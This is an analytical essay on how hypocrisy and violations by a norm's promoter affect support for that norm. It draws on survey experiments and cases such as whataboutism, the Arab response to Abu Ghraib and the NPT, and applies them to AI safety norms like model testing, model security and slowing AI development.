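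Jon Elster argued, more hopefully, that hypocrisy can have a civilising force. People who argue in public usually have to present their interests as principles that others could accept. A principle is unconvincing if it fits the speaker's interest too perfectly, and a speaker who drops it as soon as it becomes inconvenient looks like an opportunist. A government that calls for AI testing merely to slow its rivals might therefore have to test its own models. The pressure to do so depends on others being able to check, so it is likely to be weaker for secret military systems than for products on public sale.

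Finnemore and Elster both expect exposing a state's hypocrisy to push it towards its own principles. Exposure can therefore help the norm even when it hurts the promoter. Accusers also strengthen the norm, even if they don't mean to, because condemning someone for breaking a rule implies that the rule has value.

Millar regards that as a drawback of the charge of hypocrisy. In 2022 an Iranian foreign ministry spokesperson accused President Biden of hypocrisy over human rights, relying on liberal principles that Iran had previously opposed. In 1954 a letter to *The New York Times* called the Soviet Union hypocritical for ratifying the Genocide Convention, which the United States had not yet ratified. The letter criticized the ratification instead of Soviet killings.

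Her broader objection is that accusers draw attention to whether a powerful actor is consistent and away from the people it harms. Before the American Revolution, Britain criticised the colonists for keeping slaves although it had not outlawed the slave trade. American politicians complained about this double standard, but their complaint was about Britain's treatment of white colonists, not the wrong done to enslaved people. Similarly, people can debate at length whether an AI company follows its own safety policy without asking whether the policy protects the public.

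For this reason Millar thinks the charge of hypocrisy suits people who accept an order's principles and want to reform it. It is much less useful to those who want to replace the order, and is often effective against them. Climate activists still burn some fossil fuel, and critics of capitalism still lobby corporations, so their opponents can easily call them hypocrites. A small country that asks for limits on frontier AI while its ministries use American models would be open to the same charge, even though it has no part in the AI race.

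## Accusations of hypocrisy and support for punishing rule-breakers

In May 2021 Belarus forced a Ryanair plane to land in Minsk and arrested a dissident on board. The United States and the European Union condemned the act and threatened sanctions. Russia's foreign ministry accused them of double standards, recalling that the Bolivian president's plane had to land in Vienna in 2013 while Washington was looking for Edward Snowden. Answering criticism by pointing to the critic's similar misdeeds, as Russia did, is called whataboutism.

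Accusations of hypocrisy could make it harder for a state that promotes safety norms to put pressure on others. Sanctions usually harm the country that imposes them too, and a democratic government will find them hard to sustain if its own voters think it has no right to impose them.

### Pointing to America's own record

Chow and Levin (2024), in *The Diplomacy of Whataboutism and US Foreign Policy Attitudes*, measured how much support a government loses at home when it is accused of hypocrisy. In August and September 2021 they showed 2,452 American adults two stories set in 2027. In one, a foreign country secretly gives $60 million to a candidate in France's presidential election. In the other, a country holds refugees in overcrowded centres with violent guards and plans to deport them all, although some of those already sent home have died. In both, the United States criticises the country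 and threatens to punish it. The country was randomly set as Russia, Turkey or Germany. Chow and Levin chose these three because an earlier survey had found that Americans viewed Russia unfavourably, Turkey neutrally and Germany favourably.

Respondents then read the country's reply. It either declined to comment, denied the charge or accused the United States of double standards, citing one of the following:

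- an unrelated misdeed: the torture of terrorism suspects at Guantánamo and elsewhere
- an older, similar misdeed: interference in at least 23 elections between 1946 and 1959, or, in the refugee story, the internment of Japanese Americans and the return of Jewish refugees to Nazi Germany
- a recent, similar misdeed: interference in at least 23 elections since 2000, or the current treatment of refugees at the Mexican border

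| The country's reply | Approve of how the US behaved | Support sanctions |
|---|---|---|
| No comment | 56% | 59% |
| Denial | 54% | 55% |
| Unrelated US misdeed | 49% | 58% |
| Older, similar US misdeed | 43% | 50% |
| Recent, similar US misdeed | 38% | 49% |

Compared with no comment, citing a recent, similar misdeed cut approval by 18 points and support for sanctions by 10. Citing older, similar misdeeds cut approval by 13 points and support for sanctions by 9. The unrelated misdeed lowered approval by 7 points and made no clear difference to support for sanctions. If this carries over to AI, a government that threatens sanctions over an untested foreign model would lose little support if reminded of Guantánamo, but much more if shown to have recently let an untested model of its own onto the market.

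Chow and Levin's conclusion that accusations of hypocrisy hurt the United States somewhat less when the misdeeds are old holds more clearly for approval than for sanctions. Accusations about misdeeds from before 1960 reduced support for sanctions almost as much as accusations about current ones.

The sanctions figures are also the better measure of what a promoter loses. The approval question was about how the American government had behaved "in this situation", so people who had just read about American meddling may have been judging the meddling as well as the criticism. The sanctions question is less likely to have this problem. After the most damaging reply, the government lost about one in six supporters of sanctions, but about half of respondents still backed them. In the experiments on climate researchers, too, the speaker's inconsistency hurt opinions of the speaker more than it reduced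 support for what the speaker wanted.

### Who makes the accusation

Contrary to Chow and Levin's expectation, an accusation from a friendly country did no more damage than one from a hostile country. Approval fell by 21 points when Russia raised a recent, similar misdeed and by 22 when Germany did. The drop was smaller for Turkey, but their *Appendix of Diplomacy of Whataboutism and U.S. Foreign Policy Attitudes* traces this to the refugee story, where approval hardly moved, while in the election story it fell by 20 points. Chow and Levin suspect that respondents already had views about Turkey's part in the Syrian refugee crisis.

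The accuser probably mattered so little because respondents did not have to trust it. Every accusation came with a note that independent fact-checkers had confirmed it. A government that has just interfered in an election can still make a correct accusation, just as a hypocrite can give a correct warning.

Outside an experiment, accusations rarely come with such a note, and many people never hear them. Chow and Levin measured attention by checking whether respondents could recall details of the stories. A recent and similar misdeed cut approval by 25 points among the more attentive respondents but had no statistically clear effect among the less attentive, though that group was smaller. The effect on voters who only half-hear an accusation on the news is therefore probably well below 18 points.

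Approval fell by similar amounts among Democrats (14 points) and Republicans (16 points), and by more among independents (24 points). Republicans' support for sanctions, however, did not fall by a statistically significant amount.

### Doubts about motives and doubts about the right to judge

Chow and Levin asked respondents two questions that allow a rough comparison between doubts about a promoter's sincerity and doubts about its standing. The first, which is close to sincerity, was whether the American criticism reflected a genuine commitment to democracy or human rights. The second, which is closer to standing, was whether the United States was the best country to police others on the issue. They also asked whether the accused country was morally equivalent to the United States.

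Chow and Levin then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an experiment's effect comes from changing a particular belief. The method combines estimates of how much the accusation changed the belief and how much approval varies with that belief. By this estimate, lost faith in America's commitment accounted for nearly 32% of the fall in approval, or about 5 points. Doubts about America's role as policeman accounted for about 12%, and moral equivalence for about 5%. These shares should not be added together, because they were estimated separately and the beliefs overlap. Even their sum would leave about half of the effect unexplained.

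The first step of the analysis is sound because respondents were randomly assigned the reply they read. The second is weaker because researchers cannot randomly assign beliefs, so they have to assume that no hidden factor affects both a respondent's belief and their approval. A general dislike of the government could easily affect both, since it would lead people to doubt the government's motives and disapprove of its conduct whatever they had read. In the published questionnaire, the statements about belief also come after the questions on approval and sanctions, so some respondents may have chosen answers to match the verdict they had just given.

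Chow and Levin tested how strong a hidden factor would have to be to overturn each estimate. The estimate for America's commitment held up best, and the one for moral equivalence was fragile. This gives some support to the view that doubts about a country's sincerity do more damage than doubts about its standing to criticise. But the question about standing set a very high bar, because a person can think the United States has every right to criticise election meddling without thinking it the best country to police the world.

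When respondents explained their verdicts in their own words, they were about 50% more likely to mention hypocrisy if they had read about recent American meddling than if they had read "no comment". In the refugee story, the increase was only 16%. One respondent agreed that the United States applies double standards to elections and torture, but still wanted it to use its influence to protect democracy.

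### What the accused promoter can answer

In January 2022 Chow and Levin ran a second experiment with 3,200 American adults, in which the United States could reply to the accusation. All the accusations cited recent, similar misdeeds. Some respondents read no American reply, and others read one of three:

- Dismissal: the accusation is a distraction from the other country's behaviour.
- Justification: American interference in elections protects democracy, or, in the refugee story, the United States gives more humanitarian aid than any other country and has resettled more than 3.3 million refugees since 1975.
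- Admission with reform: the government has reviewed its policy on elections and is now committed to acting in line with democratic values, or it has investigated complaints about the border and taken steps to improve conditions.

| What respondents read | Approval, elections | Approval, refugees | Sanctions, elections | Sanctions, refugees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No comment from the accused country | 58% | 57% | 59% | 60% |
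| Accusation, no US reply | 38% | 40% | 47% | 49% |
| Accusation, then dismissal | 38% | 46% | 50% | 50% |
| Accusation, then justification | 41% | 47% | 49% | 55% |
| Accusation, then admission with reform | 41% | 50% | 51% | 56% |

The accusation did about as much damage as in the first experiment. In the election story, no reply repaired the damage by a statistically significant amount. In the refugee story, justification won back about 8 points of approval and admission about 11, according to Chow and Levin's unrounded figures. Both replies also restored most of the lost support for sanctions. In a further mediation analysis, renewed belief in America's commitment accounted for about 40% of this recovery, under the same assumptions as before.

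Chow and Levin suggest that Americans trust their government somewhat more on human rights than on elections. Another possible explanation is the wording of the government's replies. In the refugee story, the government could cite actions it had taken, such as resettling millions of people or improving conditions at the border. In the election story, it could offer only good motives and a promise. If that is the reason, a government accused of neglecting its own AI tests would do better to publish test results than to explain its intentions. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because the topic and the wording changed together.

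### What a drop in support does to a norm

Neither experiment measured whether respondents thought meddling in elections or mistreating refugees was wrong. Respondents who turned against sanctions may have come to think the offence less serious, which would mean less support for the norm itself, or they may have thought it just as serious and objected only to American punishment.

Many Americans may not have believed in the norm against election meddling to begin with. In one of Chow and Levin's preliminary surveys, 63% of 425 respondents thought it acceptable for the United States to interfere in foreign elections to help friendly parties. This makes it hard to attribute the results to disappointment among people who believed in the norm.

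The experiments measure how willing the promoting state's own public is to enforce the norm. They contain no evidence on whether a third country that hears the exchange becomes less willing to adopt the norm, and Chow and Levin call for research on such audiences and on publics outside the West. They also surveyed no officials. They told Duck of Minerva's *6+1 Questions* (2024) that they lacked the resources to survey the American political elites who make foreign policy.

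The gap matters for AI because governments can apply some forms of pressure with little public attention. Broad sanctions may raise prices for voters, but few voters follow the licensing rules for computer chips. Voters' doubts should therefore limit a government less when it enforces an AI norm through such technical rules.

### Denials and claims that the rule does not apply

A promoter that breaks its own norm may also face punishment itself, and its excuse then matters a great deal. *Smoke and Mirrors* (Morse and Pratt, 2025) compared three excuses that governments give when accused of breaking international law: denying the facts, challenging the law's validity (a form of contestation), and accepting the law in general but arguing that special circumstances make it inapplicable. The last resembles an exemption claimed after the fact.

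In September 2024, about 2,800 American adults read about an unnamed foreign government accused of invading a neighbour or imprisoning its opponents. In the invasion story, the government declined to comment, blamed separatists, called the traditional limits on force obsolete, or said it was defending itself against countries that harbour terrorists. Some respondents then read a rebuttal from a United Nations expert body. Morse and Pratt measured willingness to punish the government by combining support for four responses, including public condemnation and economic penalties.

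Denial lowered this measure by 0.16, about a fifth of a standard deviation (the usual spread of answers). Claiming that the law did not apply lowered it by 0.28, roughly a third of a standard deviation and more than three times the effect of learning that the accused country was a democracy. Attacking the law itself had no statistically clear effect.

Of the two successful excuses, denial made respondents less certain that the government had done what others accused it of, while the claim that the law did not apply because of special circumstances made them less outraged. The United Nations could fully offset a denial by citing evidence, but it could only partly offset the second excuse.

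Chow and Levin, by contrast, found that a denial hardly helped the accused country, probably because the facts were more certain. In their election story, American intelligence had discovered the payments, whereas Morse and Pratt's respondents read only that foreign troops "may have invaded". Outsiders can see little of what happens inside an AI laboratory or a military programme, so denials should work well there unless someone trustworthy can inspect.

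Morse and Pratt also surveyed officials. In late 2024 they messaged about 22,000 people on LinkedIn who worked in nine countries' foreign and defence ministries. About 2% took part, and 285 responses were usable, 56% of them from American officials. The overall pattern matched the public's. Claiming that the law did not apply clearly reduced willingness to punish, denial probably did, and attacking the law did not.

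The claim that the law did not apply had a large effect on officials from richer countries such as the United States and Britain, lowering their willingness to punish by 0.64, or three-quarters of a standard deviation. It had no clear effect on officials from countries such as India, Pakistan and Nigeria, who responded to denials instead. With so few officials, the differences between the two groups could be due to chance. If they are real, allies would be more sympathetic to an American or British exemption for military AI than many of the governments that the United States or Britain still has to persuade.

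An excuse that protects the government may also strengthen or weaken the rule. Morse and Pratt report that some scholars expect claims of special circumstances to strengthen international law, because a government that asks for an exception acknowledges the principle. But they warn that enough exceptions could leave the law unrecognisable. Their experiment measured willingness to punish one breach, so it cannot show which outcome is more likely.

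### Hypocrisy as leverage for weaker actors

Small states and campaign groups cannot impose serious sanctions on a great power, but they can embarrass it by exposing gaps between its commitments and its actions. Busby and Greenhill (2015), in *Ain't that a Shame?*, describe how weak actors use this tactic to make up for their lack of material power. Scholars had studied it for more than fifteen years by then, but Busby and Greenhill found no agreement on how it works or when it succeeds.

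In *Weapons of Mass Migration*, Kelly Greenhill examines governments and other groups that create or exploit refugee movements to extract concessions. Liberal democracies are the most likely targets because they have committed themselves to human rights and organised groups at home will hold them to that commitment. A government that turns refugees away after praising humanitarian ideals faces what Greenhill calls "hypocrisy costs", which are higher the more it has moralised.

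Tran (2026), in *Book Review*, reports that Greenhill identified at least 56 attempts at this kind of coercion between 1951 and 2006, and that nearly three-quarters achieved at least part of their aim. That success rate reflects more than the power of hypocrisy, because some of these coercers threatened to send more people than the target could absorb, which would worry even a government that had never mentioned human rights.

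Hypocrisy costs can also push a government in the wrong direction. Contrary to Finnemore and Elster's expectations, Greenhill found that some targeted governments tightened their asylum and immigration policies, making themselves harder to exploit. More recently, Greenhill told Tran that hypocrisy costs now play a "substantially diminished role" in many cases because governments are more willing to ignore or sidestep their traditional obligations.

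Weaker states have fewer means of coercion over AI, since a country without advanced models has nothing comparable to a refugee crisis to force the issue. It can still remind a leading state of its promises, which will work best if voters, legislators or companies in that state care about the norm. To avoid embarrassment, the leading state could test its models as promised or stop making such promises.

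## How a promoter's violations affect support for the norm abroad

In June 2020, after a police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd, an unarmed black man, Chinese newspapers ran hundreds of stories and editorials about racism in the United States. Many commentators feared that such news would damage the norm of racial equality around the world.

Chow and Levin's experiments suggest that reminders of American misdeeds make Americans less willing to punish other countries. They provide little evidence about how people in those countries view the norm. Foreigners might conclude that the norm is worthless because even its most vocal promoter ignores it, or they might start to ask how well their own government follows it.

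### Contagion and salience

Gruffydd-Jones bases the pessimistic prediction on research in psychology and economics, which finds that norm violations spread. People who see others break a norm and go unpunished learn that they could do the same, and may begin to doubt that the norm is right. High-status violators should do the most damage. Some international relations scholars reason the same way about states. Nicholas Onuf, for example, holds that actors weaken a rule every time they choose not to follow it.

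The optimistic prediction rests on salience, or how prominent a norm is in people's minds. People care more about an issue, and are easier for campaigners to mobilise, when it is prominent in the news. Elvira Rosert argues that the norm against napalm became strong because the weapon's devastating use in the Korean War put it on the agenda of anti-war campaigners, who kept it there after the war. Something similar happened after George Floyd's death. Only 12% of tweets about racism in early June 2020 mentioned Floyd or Black Lives Matter, and most discussed racism more generally. Of at least 800 related protests around the world that May and June, at least 85% were partly about racial injustice in the protesters' own country.

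These predictions differ partly because they make different assumptions about whether people see how others react to a violation. Someone who watches a neighbour drop litter usually doesn't see anyone else's reaction. But people who read about a notorious violation by a great power also read the reactions of foreign leaders, journalists and protesters, most of whom are appalled.

### American racism in the People's Daily

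Under an authoritarian government, people hear about foreign violations largely when the government wants them to. Gruffydd-Jones therefore examined how often the People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's most authoritative newspaper, wrote about racial discrimination in the United States between 1979 and 2023. The newspaper ran almost twice as many such stories in the 28 days after American criticism of human rights in China as at other times, even after allowing for how much The New York Times wrote about race. Coverage also roughly doubled after diplomatic incidents between the two countries, but that result is weaker, and a separate index of their tensions did not predict coverage.

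A promoter can therefore cause some of the publicity about its own record by criticising another state. The argument that inconsistency destroys credibility depends on the audience noticing the breach, and here the criticised government makes sure that it does.

The articles attacked the United States, but none tried to justify racial discrimination or dispute the rules against it. The newspaper mentioned the international convention against racial discrimination most often after stories about American racism. In the 28 days after those stories, it was also 50% more likely to write about minority rights in China, in overwhelmingly positive terms. Gruffydd-Jones suspects that propaganda officials were trying to reassure readers whom the American stories had made more aware of the subject.

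In April 2022, during Shanghai's COVID-19 lockdown, the authorities promoted a hashtag that called America the country with the world's biggest human rights deficit. It received more than 580 million views in one night on Weibo, a Chinese social media site, but users added the phrase "Call me by your name" and turned it into a protest against restrictions and authoritarianism in China.

### Two experiments in China

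Gruffydd-Jones tested how such news affects its readers in two online experiments, both run before Floyd's death. In the summer of 2018, 409 Chinese respondents each read one of two paragraphs. One gave neutral information about minorities around the world, and the other described discrimination in American policing, employment and surveillance. Respondents then rated how serious discrimination against minorities was in China. They also answered three questions about the norm: whether discrimination should be illegal in China, whether minorities should have preferential access to education, and whether workplaces should provide training against discrimination.

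Reading about the United States raised support for minority rights by 0.14 on a scale from 1 to 4. It also raised the rating of discrimination in China by 5 points on a 100-point scale, although chance alone would produce a difference that large about 6% of the time.

A repeat of the study in 2019, with 974 respondents, gave firmer results and measured what the Communist Party gains from the coverage. The share with a negative view of the United States rose from 59% to 69%, and the share reporting the highest level of patriotism rose from 66% to 75%. But support for minority rights rose by about 0.1, and the rating of discrimination in China rose by almost 7 points. The share who rated discrimination in China in the upper half of the scale rose from 16% to 24%. Support for the norm grew even as opinion of its promoter worsened, which is hard to reconcile with the view that a norm's support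 depends on its promoter's reputation.

However, the gain of 0.1 was only about 3% of the scale, and respondents were already highly supportive before reading about America. Some may also have given the answer that seemed more respectable after reading a critical text, without changing their minds. Gruffydd-Jones replies that even this would matter, because the news would have made people more willing to defend the norm openly, rather than to defend breaking it.

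Interviews provide some evidence against a purely superficial response. In 2016 a research team approached 70 people in public places in a city in eastern China, told them about discrimination against women in the United States and asked what they thought. Fifteen said it made the United States look hypocritical. Twenty-six brought up women's rights in China unprompted, then discussed their own concerns.

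The 2019 experiment also included a group that read about discrimination in Iran. Their answers moved in the same direction as those of the group that read about discrimination in the United States, but by less, even though respondents judged discrimination in the two countries about equally serious. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, so news of any country's violations may have had much the same effect, and America's role as a promoter of human rights may have added nothing.

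### The opposite result in India

*The transnational impacts of American discrimination against minorities* (Gruffydd-Jones, 2026) reports the opposite result in India. In July 2019, 1,313 Indians took part in a similar experiment that used the same text about the United States. Those who read it rated discrimination in India 5 points lower than the control group did, and their support for minority rights was 0.12 lower. Of those who read the text, 72% thought discrimination should be illegal, compared with 79% of the control group, and 35% strongly agreed, compared with 44%.

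Two shorter experiments in Britain, in March and September 2020, asked only about discrimination at home.

| Experiment | Respondents | Rating of discrimination at home (out of 100) | Support for minority rights (scale of 1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2018 | 409 | +5 (uncertain) | +0.14 |
| China, 2019 | 974 | +7 | +0.1 |
| India, July 2019 | 1,313 | −5 | −0.12 |
| Britain, March 2020 | 426 | +6 | Not asked |
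| Britain, September 2020 | 455 | No clear effect | Not asked |

The British result in March makes it unlikely that authoritarian rule or rivalry with the United States explains the rise in China, since Britain is a democracy and an American ally. Gruffydd-Jones thinks the better explanation is how much people were already discussing minority rights. In China the subject is heavily censored, so a paragraph about it stands out. In India it was already central to politics, so another paragraph about discrimination could hardly make people more aware of it. The governing Bharatiya Janata Party had just won an election after promising a controversial law that offered citizenship to religious minorities from neighbouring Muslim-majority countries.

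The British experiments were meant to test this explanation. By September 2020 Floyd's death had made race a prominent issue in Britain, and all respondents first read a passage about British discrimination. If prominence explained the Indian result, the American text should have made British respondents less concerned, but on average it had no effect. Prominence may therefore explain why news of violations stops increasing support for a norm, but not why it reduces support.

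The September average combined opposite reactions. After reading about the United States, liberal respondents rated British discrimination about 5 points higher and conservatives about 7 points lower. In March, too, only liberals became more concerned. Where people have already taken sides, news of a violation seems to push them further apart, so the average depends on how many are on each side.

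In India, the fall in perceived discrimination was largest among people who strongly liked the United States. They may have taken America's conduct as a guide to what is acceptable, as the contagion theory predicts. But their support for minority rights did not fall more than other people's, so this explanation fits the change in perceived discrimination better than the change in support for rights. Some respondents may simply have thought that India looked better than the United States.

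Together, these experiments show that a promoter's violations neither always weaken nor always strengthen its norm abroad. Only three of them measured support for the norm, and all the samples were more urban and educated than the populations of their countries.

### Torture after 2001

The American use of torture after the attacks of 11 September 2001 provides evidence of what governments do, which surveys cannot. It is a useful case because it involved a powerful promoter, a well-established norm and many other governments. Before 2001 the United States had helped to draft the Convention against Torture, which allows no exceptions, even in an emergency. From late 2001 until early 2009 the CIA ran a secret programme in which it abducted, detained and tortured suspected terrorists. It held at least 119 prisoners. Forty foreign governments took an active part, for example by helping with kidnappings,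 hosting secret prisons or torturing prisoners on America's behalf.

Government lawyers meanwhile wrote secret memos that redefined torture narrowly and claimed that the president could override the law. In public, officials insisted that the United States did not torture. Schmidt and Sikkink (2019), in *Breaking the Ban?*, call this "covert validity contestation", because the government professed the norm openly while rejecting its core in secret. (Kathryn Sikkink is also the co-author, with Finnemore, of the account of how norms spread.)

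Formal support for the ban on torture did not fall. No country withdrew from the convention, and more than forty joined after 2000, bringing the total to 162 by 2017. But some of the new members weakened their commitments. Ten refused to recognise the authority of the committee that monitors the convention, a higher proportion than before, and four rejected the convention's definition of torture where it conflicted with their own law. The United States had entered a similar reservation in 1994, which may have made theirs easier to justify and given them wording to copy. Few governments had challenged such reservations before 2000, but 26 did so afterwards, and Qatar withdrew its own.

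Many governments also defended the norm directly. Vincent Keating's 2014 study of public statements found that governments did not rush to adopt the American position, and Gruffydd-Jones cites it as evidence that countries responded by restating their commitment to the ban and clarifying where it applied. Schmidt and Sikkink searched about 250,000 leaked American diplomatic cables for private reactions and found no government that applauded torture or declared the norm dead. Dutch officials raised Guantánamo at every bilateral discussion of human rights for a year from August 2002. Fear that prisoners captured by Dutch special forces might end up there delayed a Dutch deployment to Afghanistan by nearly two and a half years.

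The UN committee that monitors the convention also responded. According to Lesch, a researcher on norms at the Peace Research Institute Frankfurt, it found that Israel and the United States had broken the ban in their counter-terrorism operations, and a later official commentary stated more firmly that the ban is absolute.

Compliance is harder to judge. Scores compiled from reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department show no worldwide rise in torture after 2001. If violations spread simply because governments hear about them, torture should have increased almost everywhere, since almost everyone saw the photographs from Abu Ghraib. But the forty active partners, whose scores had been about the same as other countries' in the years just before 2001, did get worse relative to them afterward.

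In *Partners in Crime*, Schmidt and Sikkink examined these partners more closely, using data on 168 countries from 1992 to 2011. They found that authoritarian partners went on to commit more abuses, including torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, while democratic partners did not. The analysis accounts for factors such as terrorist attacks, civil conflict and American military aid, but no such study can rule out every other reason these countries diverged. Closer scrutiny of America's partners could also have made their records look worse. Schmidt and Sikkink think this is unlikely to be the main cause, because European partners received intense scrutiny and, apart from Romania, did not contribute to the sharp rise in abuses in 2006 and 2007.

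They argue that governments learn by doing. A country that helps the CIA make someone disappear finds out what Washington really tolerates, and its security services may also gain money and skills. Kenya, Somalia and Djibouti had no reported disappearances in the five years before they began to cooperate with the programme. In 2007 Kenya sent 85 refugees with suspected terrorist links to Somalia, which handed them to Ethiopia. The refugees had no contact with their families or embassies, and many were tortured. The Gambia had helped the CIA transfer two men in 2002. When an American official complained in 2006 about arrests and torture there, the speaker of its parliament cited Guantánamo and said that "such things even happen in developed countries".

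### Abu Ghraib and the Arab debate on rights

Public opinion in the Arab world moved in a different direction from those security services. The political scientist Shadi Mokhtari writes in openDemocracy's *George Bush and the turn to human rights in the Arab world* that before 2001 many people there saw human rights as a Western idea and a cover for American interests. The photographs of American soldiers abusing Iraqi prisoners gave them a reason to use the language of rights themselves. An activist in Amman told Mokhtari in 2006 that Abu Ghraib had probably done more than anything else to make people understand the concept.

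Arab governments tolerated the protests because their target was the United States. Some leaders joined in, including President Mubarak of Egypt, who called the abuse contrary to all human values. Local activists then used this tolerance to raise abuses at home. As Mokhtari recalls in American University's *How Did 9/11 Change Human Rights Politics in the U.S.*, they asked, "What about our own Abu Ghraibs and Guantanamos?" In Jordan, human rights groups gained access to the country's prisons for the first time, and public pressure eventually led King Abdullah to close one of the most notorious.

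This history fits the salience theory well, and it includes a change in policy as well as in opinion. But the evidence comes mainly from interviews and observation, and Mokhtari stresses that Arab populations' own experience of repression did more than American abuses to produce the 2011 uprisings. Governments can also learn to prevent a repeat. Gruffydd-Jones notes that when new reports of American torture appeared in 2014, Arab leaders were far less willing to publicise them than they had been ten years earlier.

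### Why support can rise while compliance falls

The newspaper reader in Amman and the intelligence officer who worked with the CIA probably reacted differently to the same American policy because they learned about it in different ways. The reader saw the photographs along with worldwide condemnation and came to care more about the norm, while the officer became more willing to break it after seeing a powerful ally treat abduction and torture as normal work.

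Governments can also easily support a norm by condemning another country's violations. At the United Nations in 2007, China, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Cuba argued that America's record left it with no standing to speak on human rights. They accepted the ban on torture in making this argument, which also helped them deflect criticism of their own conduct. Other governments borrowed American excuses. In 2004, a European official told American diplomats that Sudan had adopted the concept of "illegal combatants" to justify some of its actions.

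Support for a norm restrains a government mainly when the norm is enforced. Schmidt and Sikkink found that officials resisted American requests most firmly where they expected to answer to courts or voters. In 2004 an Irish official warned that if an aircraft carrying prisoners stopped at Shannon airport, government lawyers might have to conclude that Ireland was breaking the torture conventions. Britain began requiring a formal request for every American intelligence flight through its territory. In 2009 an Italian court convicted 23 Americans, in their absence, of kidnapping a suspect in Milan. Authoritarian governments that worked with the United States faced no comparable risk from courts or voters.

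A leading AI state could produce the same divergence between public and official support. Suppose it asks other countries to test AI systems before use, then invites an ally's security service to help it deploy an untested one. If this leaks, voters in many countries may support testing more. But the ally's officials will have learned that testing is optional when the matter is urgent, and they decide what gets tested unless a court or regulator can hold them to account.

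### When a violation might strengthen a norm

Gruffydd-Jones limits the strengthening effect to cases like American racism, where the norm is already widely accepted, the public reaction is critical, and the violator does not dispute the norm. If allies or local media defend the violation, people may conclude that it was acceptable. If the violator argues that the norm is wrong, people hear reasons to reject the norm in addition to seeing it broken.

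These conditions were not enough in India, where most respondents supported the norm and the American text did not dispute it. The text also contained no foreign criticism of the United States, so the experiment cannot show whether such criticism would have changed the result. But support rose in China with the same text. It probably also matters that people have not already taken sides on the subject at home.

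The condition that a norm be widely accepted may be too strict. There was no strong norm against napalm when the Korean War began, and its use in the war helped create one. The war caused visible suffering, which gave people a reason to object even without a rule to cite.

This is a problem for AI safety norms because a breach usually has no visible victim. If a company releases an untested model and nothing happens, the release looks like evidence that the test was unnecessary. Competitors see a rule broken without punishment or harm, which is when violations should be most likely to spread. If the model causes a serious accident, the violation may instead strengthen support for testing, as the use of napalm in Korea strengthened support for restricting napalm.

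With that reservation, the norm that developers should secure their models comes closest to meeting the conditions. Hardly anyone defends poor security, and a theft would embarrass the company publicly in a way it could not easily present as a principled choice. The norm that humans must stay in control of AI also has few open opponents, but it is so vague that the public often could not tell whether anyone had broken it, which makes a strong reaction unlikely.

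Testing and incident reporting meet the conditions only in part. Many governments and companies endorse testing in general but can dispute which tests are necessary, so a developer that skips one can argue that it was unnecessary. A developer caught hiding an accident has no such defense and would probably be criticized, but if the accident stays hidden, the violation never becomes news.

Rival governments might provide some of the publicity. If the United States criticised Chinese AI companies for careless releases, Chinese state media would have the same motive to report American lapses as they have had to report American racism. Chinese readers might then ask how carefully their own companies test. This is a guess, based on extending the example of racism to AI safety, and readers would respond this way only if the authorities had not already made AI safety a matter of national loyalty.

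The norm of slowing AI development fails most clearly, because it is not widely accepted and developers who speed up often say openly that going faster is right, or that stopping would give the lead to someone worse.

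## When other states comply only if the promoter does

A government can believe the warnings about advanced AI and agree that development should slow, but still refuse to slow down alone. It may expect to lose more than it gains if the promoter doesn't slow down too, even if it has no doubts about the promoter's sincerity or standing. This is conditional cooperation, in which an actor complies only if enough others do.

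### A rule for when a state complies

Suppose that a state complies with a norm if

s + r·x > c

Here c is what the state gives up by complying, and s is what it gains by complying whatever anyone else does. The variable r is the extra gain from complying if the promoter also complies, and x is the probability the state assigns to the promoter complying.

Let the cost be 4. If s is 5, the state complies even when it is certain that the promoter won't. If s is 1 and r is 6, the state complies only if 1 + 6x exceeds 4, which means x must exceed 0.5. If it thinks the promoter is 40% likely to comply, it expects to gain 3.4 and refuses. At 60%, it expects to gain 4.6 and complies. For some states, the promoter's compliance isn't enough. If s is 1 and r is 2, the state gains only 3 even if the promoter is certain to comply, so the promoter would have to add aid or sanctions.

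It is easy to overestimate r. If the United States slowed its AI developers, China would be safer whether or not it slowed its own, so this added safety gives China no reason to comply. Only gains that China would lose by racing belong in r, such as an American slowdown that would end if China raced.

If other states comply only when the promoter does, the promoter's past matters only as evidence of what it will do next. A government with a bad record that now admits inspectors may be more likely to comply than one with a clean record and a growing temptation to cheat.

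A promoter's conduct can also change s, because the gain from complying depends on how serious the danger seems. In the earlier calculation, a developer's warning raised a government's belief in a severe risk from 0.5 to 0.69, and the developer's racing lowered it to 0.62. If a safety rule is worth 7 to that government when the risk is severe and nothing otherwise, s rises from 3.5 to about 4.8 after the warning and falls to about 4.3 after the racing. With a cost of 4, the government starts to comply because of the warning and continues despite the racing.

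### Where securing, testing and slowing belong

Only the ratios between the numbers for each norm matter, so the cost can stay at 4 throughout, even though slowing down costs far more than guarding a model. The values below are invented and describe a state that has leading AI developers of its own.

| Norm | s | r | The state complies if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing models | 5 | 1 | Always |
| Testing before release | 3 | 3 | x exceeds 0.33 |
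| Slowing development | 1 | 6 | x exceeds 0.5 |

The order is easier to defend than the numbers. A country, like a company, has its own reasons to guard its models, including the risk that thieves could use them to attack it. Those reasons are just as strong when security in the promoter's country is careless. Compliance with this norm could still be less certain because protection against the best foreign spies costs much more than ordinary security, and because a company that publishes its models for anyone to download has no theft to prevent.

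Testing finds faults that would often hurt a country's own users first, which is a reason to test even if other states don't. But tests take time, and companies that skip them reach the market sooner. A two-day test can probably be grouped with security measures, while one that delays a release by six months is closer to slowing down development.

If any leading developer could cause a catastrophe, one country's restraint leaves most of the danger in place, so s for slowing down stays fairly small even if the danger is great. A greater danger raises r instead, because the country gains more from a slowdown that includes its rivals. If the danger came only from its own models, a government that feared a catastrophe should slow down whatever others did.

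### Nuclear restraint and the promise to disarm

The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty looks like a conditional bargain. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, and every member, including the five recognised nuclear powers, promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. The five still have their weapons. If most other countries had made their restraint depend on disarmament, we would expect many of them to have built a bomb by now.

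In the 1960s some people predicted that 20 to 25 states could soon have nuclear weapons. Scheinman (2021) points out that the number of nuclear-armed states was the same as thirty years earlier, since South Africa had given up its weapons and North Korea had built some. For most countries, then, s has exceeded c. A bomb is expensive, invites sanctions and may provoke a neighbour into building one too.

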